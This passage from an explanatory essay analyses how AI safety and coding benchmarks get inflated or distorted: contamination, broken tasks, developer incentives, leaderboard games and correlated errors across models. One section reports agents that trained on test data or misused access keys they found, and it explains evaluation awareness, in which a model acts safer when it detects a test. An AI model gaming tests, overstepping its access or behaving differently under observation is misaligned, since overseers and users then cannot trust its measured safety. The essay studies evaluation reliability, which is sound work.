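The large drops could still come from harder prompts, since Young wrote the new ones and acknowledges a possible bias toward attacks expected to succeed. Results from the weak filters don't settle the question, because a filter that misses most harmful prompts has little accuracy to lose. Young also concedes that the data can't prove the filters had trained on the public prompts (contamination). Separating the two causes would take new prompts matched to the old ones in style and difficulty. Under either explanation, the filter's 91% score on public prompts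 gave buyers a poor idea of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

Deniz and colleagues tested models with a system that generates new harmful requests from records of real AI incidents, then compared the resulting ranking with an existing leaderboard based on fixed tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The leaderboard's overall safety score and the new test had a τ of −0.016. Among the 14 models in the main results, Phi-4 fell from second place to seventh, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from last to third.

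What looks like severe overfitting may partly result from the leaderboard's overall score, which combined two kinds of test. Seven of its nine tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and two measured whether their output contains harmful language. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of models. Mixing the two kinds may matter less on other leaderboards. For the ten models that HELM Safety also covers, HELM's full average matched the new ranking slightly better (τ = 0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (τ = 0.511).

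Overfitting and differences in the kind of request might each explain some of the remaining disagreement. Random variation in generating the new items explains little of it, because independently generated versions of the new test agreed on about 97% of pairs.

The scores are less informative than the rankings. Five models that scored at least 93% on the fixed tests handled fewer than 70% of the new requests safely. However, Deniz and colleagues chose items that many models failed or that divided the models, so we should expect lower scores and wider gaps. The new test also separated two Gemma-3 models that had nearly tied on the fixed tests. The model with 1 billion parameters scored 93.3% on the fixed tests and 93.8% on the new one, while the model with 27 billion scored 92.2% and 85.5%.

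### What can a score above 70% show on a flawed test?

SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, is a clear case of scores rising beyond the range in which a test works well. Models have to add features to real software, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because the older benchmark had become increasingly contaminated. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

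In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Human-supervised software agents then judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. The pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. So at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers'.

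OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- Some tests are too strict and demand details that the instructions don't mention.
- Some instructions leave out requirements that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Some instructions are misleading.
- Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Only the last fault makes a task easier. It was the main problem in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults. It could have inferred a missing requirement from the surrounding code or guessed well. It could also have seen the original solution in training, since the public tasks come from public software projects. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, so a result above 70% isn't proof of cheating.

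The audit doesn't erase the progress either. The improvement on sound tasks is smallest if the weaker model passed only sound tasks and the stronger model passed every broken one.

| | 23.3% pass rate | 80.3% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 170 | 587 |
| Sound tasks passed, agents' count | At most 32% | At least 73% |
| Sound tasks passed, engineers' count | At most 35% | At least 70% |

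Models therefore at least doubled their success on sound tasks, assuming the tasks the filter didn't flag are sound. Comparisons between top scores are much less reliable, because a four-point lead is only 29 tasks, far fewer than the broken tasks that still separate high scores.

A safety benchmark can have the same problem near its ceiling. AILuminate's "Excellent" grade allows at most 12 violating replies in 12,000. If its evaluator wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable replies, a perfectly safe model would be marked for about 60 violations and miss the grade. Its developer could then reach "Excellent" only by training the model to avoid whatever the evaluator wrongly flags, for instance by refusing more often.

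## What changes when developers and models know what the test rewards?

A developer who trains a model to avoid an evaluator's false alarms is responding to the test as well as to the danger it is meant to measure. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which someone reacts to a measure in pursuit of their own aims. Unlike errors that favor a model by luck, or scores pushed beyond the range where they are reliable, this effect depends on what developers want and how much they know about the test.

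### Using a measure and being paid to raise it

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own aim and uses the regulator's known rule to achieve it. For example, some electricity markets use a program with known criteria to set output and prices. Manheim describes how Enron, an American energy company, legally scheduled power plant maintenance so that the program would set prices in its favour.

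An agent can do this without tampering with the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's measure is the goal plus an error *X*, and the agent selects options for which its own aim multiplied by *X* is high. Suppose a developer has four models, all truly safe on 95% of prompts. The evaluator overrates two by 3 points and underrates the other two by 3. The developer also wants users to stay online longer.

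| Score | Effect on time online | Effect × error | Developer | Buyer with a 97% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | +1 | +3 | Offers it | Accepts it |
| 98% | −1 | −3 | Drops it | |
| 92% | +1 | −3 | Drops it | |
| 92% | −1 | +3 | Offers it | Rejects it |

The two models on offer have an average effect of zero on time online, so the developer's choice looks neutral. The buyer's pass mark then removes the model that works against the developer's aim. This works only if the developer knows in which direction the evaluator errs on each model.

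The other form is the cobra effect, in which the regulator's own incentive backfires. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story with caution, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether it is true. A developer with no interest in disclaimers may start adding them everywhere once buyers pay more for a high grade. It may also test more checkpoints because a pass is worth more, which makes regressional Goodhart worse. Removing the reward would stop both responses, but it wouldn't remove an aim that a developer already had.

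### Three ways to gain the same seven points

If a model's score rises from 90% to 97%, one possible reason is that its training data included test items. This can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the internet, or on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the term "benchmark-specific training" for deliberately including benchmark datasets in training.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a likely case of leakage. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. If it had been equally likely to solve each of the 20, the chance that the ten it solved would all be older ones was less than one in 180,000. But the recent problems may have been harder.

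A developer can also train on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without using the benchmark's items. The term comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024). *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) mentions two examples: writing training data in the benchmark's format, and tuning a model with feedback that follows the benchmark's scoring rules. Benchmark rules often don't prohibit this practice, and outsiders find it hard to detect.

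Finally, the developer may have made the model safer in general, which also raised its test score. The table shows how each case might look if it occurred alone.

| What the developer did | Original test | New items from the same source | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on leaked items | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained on the test task | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Made the model safer in general | 97% | 97% | 97% |

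New items expose memorized answers, but a model that has practised the test task does well on them too. To distinguish practice from general improvement, testers need a different kind of test or evidence from real use. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *The Evaluation Game* that a safety auditor who ignores how developers adapt can't tell a genuine fix from a memorized patch. Wang therefore treats a benchmark as all the variants an evaluator can generate from its prompts, rather than a fixed list.

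Training on the test task can be honest. If a model fails blunt requests for dangerous advice, a developer who trains it on similar requests is fixing a real fault. MLCommons provides practice prompts for this purpose. But the score misleads readers because they take it as evidence about much more than blunt requests.

Preparing for the test can also make a less safe model score higher than a safer one. Suppose one developer doesn't prepare, and its model is safe on 95% of prompts both on the test and in real use. A competitor's model starts at 93% on both, and training on the test task adds 4 points to its test score but only 1 point to its safety in real use. It now scores 97% but is safe on only 94% of prompts in real use, so it ranks above the safer model even though nobody has cheated. If both developers had prepared in the same way, the ranking would be right, but both scores would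 be 3 points too high.

### A game between an evaluator and a developer

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask how an evaluator could make broad improvement the developer's best strategy. In their game, a task is any instrument that measures a model's performance, and each task has a weight for how much it matters to society. The evaluator wants the highest weighted average over all tasks, but knows only some of them. The developer wants the highest published score and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't. The game has three steps:

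1. The evaluator publishes the scoring rule and the method for choosing tasks, which may be random.
2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks by that method and publishes the score.

Suppose five risks matter equally, but the evaluator can test only four. The fifth might be harm that emerges over a long conversation. The developer can build either of two models.

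| Model | Each of the four tested risks | Fifth risk | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Broad | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |

If the evaluator publishes a fixed test of the four risks, the developer builds the specialized model, and society loses 4.6 points. Truong and colleagues prove that a published fixed set that omits relevant tasks can never guarantee the best outcome. Their proof adds a very important omitted task that the top-scoring model handles badly. A fixed test can still be harmless, as it would be here if the model that did best on the four tested risks also did best on the fifth.

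Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden collection. A developer who thinks all five risks are equally likely to come up expects 90.4% from the specialized model and 95% from the broad one, so it builds the broad one. It would make the same choice if it gave the fifth risk any chance above about 8%. The evaluator gets this result without a test for the fifth risk, but only because the developer thinks the collection covers more risks than it does.

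The quality of the outcome therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4*B* × *D*

where *B* is the largest difference between two models on any single task, and *D* is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the weights that society gives the tasks. To calculate *D*, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights and halve the total. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap.

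For instance, a developer might give the fifth risk a 4% chance and each of the others 24%. The distance *D* is then 0.16. The developer expects 96.5% from the specialized model, builds it, and causes the same loss of 4.6 points. With *B* at 35 points, the bound is 22.4 points, which is correct but loose. A tighter version of the same argument gives 2*B* × *D*, or 11.2 points.

### How a hidden test leaks

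One random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would normally use several and repeat the test for later models. In Truong and colleagues' repeated game, the developer learns which tasks came up in each round. After the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks from a universe of *F*, the loss is at most

4*B* × *m* / (*m* + *F*)

The proof assumes that the developer knows all *F* tasks, starts with beliefs that match what society values, and gives those beliefs as much weight as *F* observations. After *m* revelations, a share *m*/(*m* + *F*) of its beliefs comes from the tasks it has seen, and the rest from its original beliefs.

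With 1,000 tasks and 200 revelations, that share is one sixth, so the bound is 0.67*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound becomes useless once *m* exceeds *F*/3, or about 333 tasks. With the tighter constant, the bound is 0.33*B* at 200 tasks and remains useful until *m* reaches *F*. The actual loss may be smaller than either bound. If the revealed tasks were representative of what matters, learning about them would do little harm.

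The example with five risks shows the harm when the tasks aren't representative. Suppose the developer's initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen one task for each risk. After it sees eight more tasks, none about the fifth risk, it puts the chance of that risk at 1 in 13, or 7.7%. That is just low enough for the specialized model to look better.

An evaluator can slow this down by revealing few tasks per round, but the score is then noisier. The table assumes 1,000 tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points in a model's results across tasks.

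| Tasks revealed per round | Standard deviation of the score | Round in which the 4*B* bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 334th |
| 25 | 4 points | 14th |
| 100 | 2 points | 4th |

Truong and colleagues propose correcting the test repeatedly. Evaluators can use incident reports and audits to find what they have missed, then give it more weight. Correction also makes the developer's knowledge outdated. If each correction replaces a tenth of the test's weight, the developer's useful knowledge levels off at about ten rounds of tasks. At 20 tasks per round, that is the same 200 tasks as before, so the bound stays near 0.67*B* instead of rising.

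In a simulation with 400 tasks built from a general-knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing without correction, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more. With correction, it rose and then fell. The worst combination was publishing everything and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks. They also note that updating can be slow, as when Stanford's HELM project added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Safety poses a further difficulty, because incident reports reveal a risk missing from the benchmark only after it has hurt someone.

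### What several developers can learn together

The game has only one developer, so applying it to a whole field is an inference. How it applies depends on whether developers face the same tasks.

If the evaluator draws 20 separate tasks for each developer and publishes the results task by task, developers can learn from each other's results without cooperating. A single developer would need ten rounds to see 200 tasks, while ten developers would see 200 after the first round and 400 after the second, by which time the 4*B* bound is useless. With the five risks and one task per developer per round, four developers would need two rounds to learn what one developer learns in eight.

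If all developers face the same 20 tasks in each round, pooling shows which models did well and lets developers study how those models differ, but it doesn't reveal any more tasks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports a catch-up effect across 12 developers' flagship models on the Arena leaderboard, which suggests that developers respond to how far they trail their rivals. The effect could have other explanations, such as improvements being easier for whoever is behind.

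Giving every developer the same tasks also creates more opportunities for a leak. Truong and colleagues point out in their paper on private benchmarks that testing a commercial model usually means sending each prompt to the developer's computers, where the developer can store it. If each of ten developers independently had a 2% chance of letting a given prompt get into training data, the chance that at least one did so would be 18%. An evaluator therefore has to choose between using the same tasks for everyone, which allows fair comparison but exposes each task to more developers, and using different tasks for each developer, which exposes more of the collection sooner.

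This speed-up depends on what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator would reveal much less if it published overall scores without describing the tasks, or if it sent each developer only its own results.

### Does competition still put the best model first?

Chen and colleagues study whether the best model still wins when all developers train for the test, as it would if their efforts cancelled out. In their game, each developer's model has an underlying quality, and the developer can spend effort on benchmark-specific training to raise the model's score. Rewards depend only on rank. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

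They first show that whenever such an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models by underlying quality, and no developer trains specifically for the benchmark. The result assumes, among other things, that extra training brings diminishing returns and that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model at higher scores.

However, there is no equilibrium if moving up one place is worth more than it costs to overtake the model there. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and the weaker developer can overtake the stronger one by spending 10 on extra training. It does so and gains 60. The stronger developer then trains just enough to regain the lead, so the weaker one has wasted its money and either spends more or gives up. If it gives up, the stronger developer no longer needs its extra training and stops, and the weaker one can then overtake it for 10 again.

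Chen and colleagues consider only equilibria in which each developer picks a definite level of effort, and their theorem doesn't show how often the wrong model leads while the race continues. They also assume that scores have no noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyzes a race between two equally matched laboratories with noisy scores. That race can reach an equilibrium if the noise is large enough compared with the prize, but both laboratories then put in the same effort, and only one of their models goes into use.

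As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator train every model on the same small amount of task data before testing it. This uses up the easy gains, so further preparation raises scores only slightly. They tried it with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on a pronoun-resolution test. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common training, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

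The second number is extrapolated more than a hundredfold from curves fitted to at most 3,000 steps. It supports any particular figure less well than it supports the claim that overtaking becomes much harder. *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks* (Heckel, 2026) notes that suitable training data is often hard to find and that results vary with the data chosen.

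The remedy works less well for safety tests. Training a model on safety tasks changes how safely it behaves, so the score would measure the model after the evaluator's training, while users would get the model without that training. Such a test might rank developers fairly, but it couldn't show that a released model meets a required level of safety.

Under a pass mark, unlike a ranking, a developer's reward depends only on its own score, so rivals needn't keep trying to outscore each other. But every developer within reach of the mark has a reason to train its model for the test. If passing is worth 60 and each point gained through test-specific training costs 10, a developer can profitably raise a model's score from 92% to a pass mark of 97%, even if the training does not make the model any safer.

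### When the model itself responds to the test

AI agents now do some of the work of training models, and they can cheat on a test without anyone telling them to. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can carry out the later stages of training with limited computing power. The benchmark's documentation records agents that trained on test data, downloaded models that others had already tuned, or misused access keys they had found. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* concludes that evaluators can no longer assume compliance with the rules. This matters for benchmarks that rely on developers' declarations, because a developer who delegates training to such an agent could sincerely declare that the rules were followed when the agent had broken them.

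A model under test may also recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it distorts a score if the model behaves differently when it notices a test. Let *q* be the share of test items the model recognizes, *a* its rate of safe replies on those items and *b* its rate on the rest. If the model never mistakes a real request for a test, its true safety is *b*, and the score error is

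*q* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the model replies safely to 99% of the items it recognizes and 90% of the others.

| Share of items recognized | Score | Score error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 91.8% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 94.5% | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 97.2% | 7.2 points |

If a model recognizes 80% of test items and answers all of those safely, it passes a test that requires 97% safe replies even though one in ten of its replies to real users is unsafe. A longer test or a retest on similar new items wouldn't help, because the model would recognize those items about as often. Keeping the items secret doesn't remove this error either, because a new prompt can still look like a test.

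Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour. Otherwise, *a* equals *b* and the error is zero. The error could also be negative, for example if a model answered a dangerous request because it concluded that the request was fictional and nobody could get hurt. Evaluators therefore need to measure the difference in behaviour as well as the rate of recognition.

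Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests can remain informative about real use only if evaluators account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. One response is to make test items look more like real use. An online essay, *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, argues that this becomes prohibitively difficult as systems grow more intelligent, because they respond to more features of their situation and a test has to match all of them. That argument is strongest for artificial scenarios. Samples of real conversations match real use by definition, but they contain few examples of rare harms, and privacy limits how evaluators can use them.

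If models from several developers recognize the same benchmark, they share at least part of the resulting error. A famous public test seems especially vulnerable because descriptions and discussions of it end up in everyone's training data. This is an inference, and checking it would require measuring *q*, *a* and *b* for each model on the same items.

### Should the test be open or hidden?

Publishing a test lets outsiders reproduce the results, examine what the items measure and find faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, covered the benchmark's public tasks. The owner of a secret test could run the same kind of audit, but outsiders would have to trust the owner to do so and to publish the result even if it was embarrassing.

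In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest. A company that runs a secret test may sell access to it or advise the developers it evaluates, and may shape the test in their favour. A growing number of secret tests could also produce conflicting rankings that outsiders cannot explain.

Secrecy keeps test items out of training data for as long as it lasts, but it does less to stop developers from training models on the same kind of task.

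Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's prompts, answers and scoring thresholds secret while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American university entrance test, similarly keeps current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government's tests of face-recognition software also use secret data, often kept secret even after a test is over, and publish detailed results. AILuminate comes fairly close to this model, with secret official prompts and published guidelines.

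Publishing the design has a drawback in the evaluation game, because developers learn which risks the test leaves out. From the full list of AILuminate's 12 hazards, they can see that doing poorly on any other hazard will not lower their score. But hiding the list would keep buyers from seeing the same gap, which seems worse for a safety test, because a buyer who knows about a gap can look for other evidence.

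An evaluator can leave developers with some uncertainty by publishing the test's categories but not their weights. Truong and colleagues cite an economics paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. The person being evaluated then has to spread effort across several measures. This can work better than the best fully open scheme if they dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about which measures are easiest to improve. Both conditions might well hold for an AI company that would lose a major contract by failing.

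Another option is to use each test only once. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends contests with new tasks, in which independent teams work in parallel for a limited time. If everyone submits before any results appear, nobody can learn from a competitor's score on those tasks. The organizer can publish the tasks afterward for outsiders to check without affecting that contest, though publishing them will help developers prepare for the next one if its tasks are similar. Models that appear between contests would have to wait for the next one to be tested, and the organizer would have to keep paying for new tasks.

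## Why do errors line up across developers instead of cancelling out?

A regulator who distrusts any single score might average the scores of ten developers' models to estimate how safe the field is. Errors specific to one developer tend to cancel in that average, but errors the developers share remain. A shared benchmark is one reason errors might line up, but developers also share training data, methods and model designs.

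### How many independent developers is a group worth?

Suppose the scores of *k* developers each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two developers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

With independent errors, it would be σ²/*k*. The effective number of developers is the number with independent errors whose average would be just as reliable:

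*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.6, ten developers are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Developers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand developers count as fewer than two independent ones. This is still optimistic, because ρ covers only errors that vary, for example with the choice of prompts. A constant shared error, such as the 3 points in the earlier examples, doesn't affect ρ, so the formula leaves it out.

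The same arithmetic applies to the language models that judge replies on benchmarks such as AILuminate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products in online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between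 judges of different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another from the same family.

Correlation between models' errors reduces the winner's expected gain from luck to √(1−ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent, and Mania and colleagues credit it with slowing the overuse of test sets. But the error that all the models share shifts their average score by its full amount, even though it doesn't affect which model wins. The table shows both effects for ten equally safe models on the 500-prompt test from the earlier examples.

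| Correlation between errors | Average inflation of the top score | Standard deviation of the ten-model average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 0.31 points |
| 0.6 | 0.95 points | 0.78 points |
| 0.9 | 0.47 points | 0.93 points |

Correlated errors therefore help a buyer choose between models, but they make it harder for a regulator to tell whether the whole field is safe enough.

Correlated errors also make false passes cluster. If 20 developers each have a 2% chance of passing with a substandard model, the expected number of false passes is 0.4 whatever the correlation. If the errors are independent, there will usually be no false passes or one. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 98% chance of no false passes and a 2% chance that all 20 developers pass falsely.

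### How a shared test creates overlap

Models that start with unrelated weaknesses can end up with related ones if their developers all fix the failures found by the same test. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, and each of two models has a 20% chance of each kind, independently of the other. On average, each model has 20 of these failures, and the two models share 4.

Both developers then tune their models to a benchmark that covers 60 of the 100 kinds, and remove every failure it can detect. Each model has 8 failures left on average, all among the 40 untested kinds. For any one of those kinds, the chance that both models fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so they share 1.6 failures on average.

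If each developer had instead used its own test of 60 kinds, chosen independently at random, each model would still have 8 failures left. But on average only 16 kinds would be missing from both tests, so the models would share 0.64 failures.

| | Failures per model | Failures shared by both | Correlation across the 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Tuned to the same 60 kinds | 8 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
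| Tuned to separate sets of 60 | 8 | 0.64 | 0 |

The difference grows with the number of developers. With ten models, the expected number of kinds on which at least half fail is 3.3 before tuning. It falls to 1.3 if all ten developers tune to the same test, and to 0.06 if each tunes to a different one.

Tuning to the shared test still reduced the number of shared failures, from 4 to 1.6. The harm is that the models' failures become less independent, which a user who talks to only one model wouldn't notice. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's replies would notice, because the second model misses 20% of the first one's failures after shared tuning, compared with 8% after separate tuning. Separate tests also have a disadvantage, since they scatter the remaining failures more widely. With ten developers, at least one model would fail on about 57 of the 100 kinds after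 separate tuning, compared with 36 after shared tuning, so a regulator would have more problems to track down.

This assumes that tuning doesn't change the failure rate on the untested kinds. If tuning draws effort away from them and that rate rises from 20% to 32%, each model has 12.8 failures, still well below the original 20, but the two models share 4.1, slightly more than before anyone tuned. If lessons from the tested kinds instead carry over and halve the rate to 10%, each model has 4 failures and the two share only 0.4.

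### How often do real models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparisons use multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

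Models from the same company coincided about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture (the underlying model design) added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also coincided more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

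These rates can't be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number of developers, because ρ depends on how often two models fail on the same question. Kim and colleagues look only at questions both models got wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. Two models that fail on unrelated questions but always choose the most tempting wrong option would have a rate of 100%, even though ρ is zero. If they instead failed on the same questions but picked at random among three wrong options, ρ would be 1 and the rate only 33%. On a safety test that marks replies as safe or unsafe, there is only one way to be wrong, so the rate would always be 100%.

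Faulty answer keys can also make errors coincide, especially among good models. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models otherwise make independent, random mistakes. If each model picks the right answer 60% of the time, then on questions where both are marked wrong, they give the same answer 37% of the time. If each picks the right answer 90% of the time, that figure rises to 78%, because most of their joint errors are now correct answers marked wrong. So the higher rate among accurate models doesn't by itself prove that better models reason more similarly.

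Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to ρ. It is the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, divided by the largest possible excess. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of pass-or-fail items by chance. If they agree on 91%, the excess is 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so the measure is 0.5. For two equally accurate models on pass-or-fail items, this equals the correlation between their errors. On multiple-choice questions, the measure also accounts for which options the models prefer and how strongly.

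Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend in their preliminary analysis, and they leave its causes open.

They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled the judge, even after controlling for accuracy. The tests used knowledge questions, but a similar bias could affect safety scores. If a judge fails to recognize a certain kind of harmful reply, and the models under test tend to give such replies for the same reason, the benchmark will overrate all of them.

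### Does the outcome itself inflate the correlation?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher figure for forecasts. It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

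Part of that correlation arises because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% was too high. If two people each picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as forecasts, and half of the questions resolved as yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated.

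The models were far better than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't the right amount to subtract, but their Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) allow a rough correction. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts were the true probabilities, its score would measure only the luck in how events turned out, which all three models share. Removing that luck and each model's average bias lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5.

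If the crowd's forecasts were imperfect, luck was a smaller part of the errors and the corrected figure should be higher. The models may also have seen some outcomes during training, which makes the correction less certain. A value between 0.5 and 0.77 seems likely. Even at 0.5, three models are equivalent to only 1.5 independent forecasters, so Spiro's main conclusion that consulting several models adds little diversity still holds, though less strongly.

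A smaller part of Kim and colleagues' study may have the same problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and defined error as the difference from a human rating. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, but if a human rater misjudged a résumé, that mistake would appear in all 20 models' errors for it.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decisions depend on the same or very similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze employers who rank job applicants. Each employer may do better by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if all of them use the same one, the overall quality of hiring can fall. Employers who share an algorithm repeat its mistakes instead of making their own judgments about the applicants others have passed over.

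Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result gives little reassurance about safety testing, because employers compete for a limited supply of applicants, while any number of developers can release models with the same fault.

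Others doubt that the measurements show monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the overall correlation is 0.30.

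Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for difficulty, the correlations between models became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then showed that this correction for question difficulty can go too far. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlations almost disappeared. With no other models for comparison, the method had treated OpenAI's shared weaknesses as difficult questions. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

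Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the HELM models form a monoculture, but they see evidence of some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, which include more varied developers. Models in that data fell into two clusters that seemed to follow shared origin, such as a common contributor or model family, more closely than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

Adjusting for difficulty could also hide the effect of a shared benchmark. In the example with 100 kinds of failure, both models fail on 20% of the untested kinds and on none of the tested ones. A statistical adjustment would count the untested kinds as difficult and make the two models' failures look independent, even though the shared test created the whole correlation of 0.13. The adjustment is reasonable for someone asking whether models are similar in ways that difficulty doesn't explain. It doesn't help a company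 that needs a second model to catch the first one's failures, because both will fail more often on the hard cases, whatever made them hard.

### Do competing developers end up alike?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Raman, Fang and Chen, provides the main evidence against the idea that competing on a common leaderboard makes models interchangeable. In their game, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. A production function describes how much capability that investment produces. The developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a competitor, weighted by how much each capability counts, minus its costs.

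If all developers have the same production function and returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all build identical models. If their production functions are only similar, their models can also be similar, as long as the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences don't lead to very different investments.

Comparative advantage can keep models different. In one example, two capabilities count equally, and each of two developers is four times as productive in one as in the other, with opposite strengths. Each invests one unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness. A little more investment in its strength would then return exactly the amount invested, while the same investment in its weakness would return only half as much, so neither developer has a reason to imitate the other.

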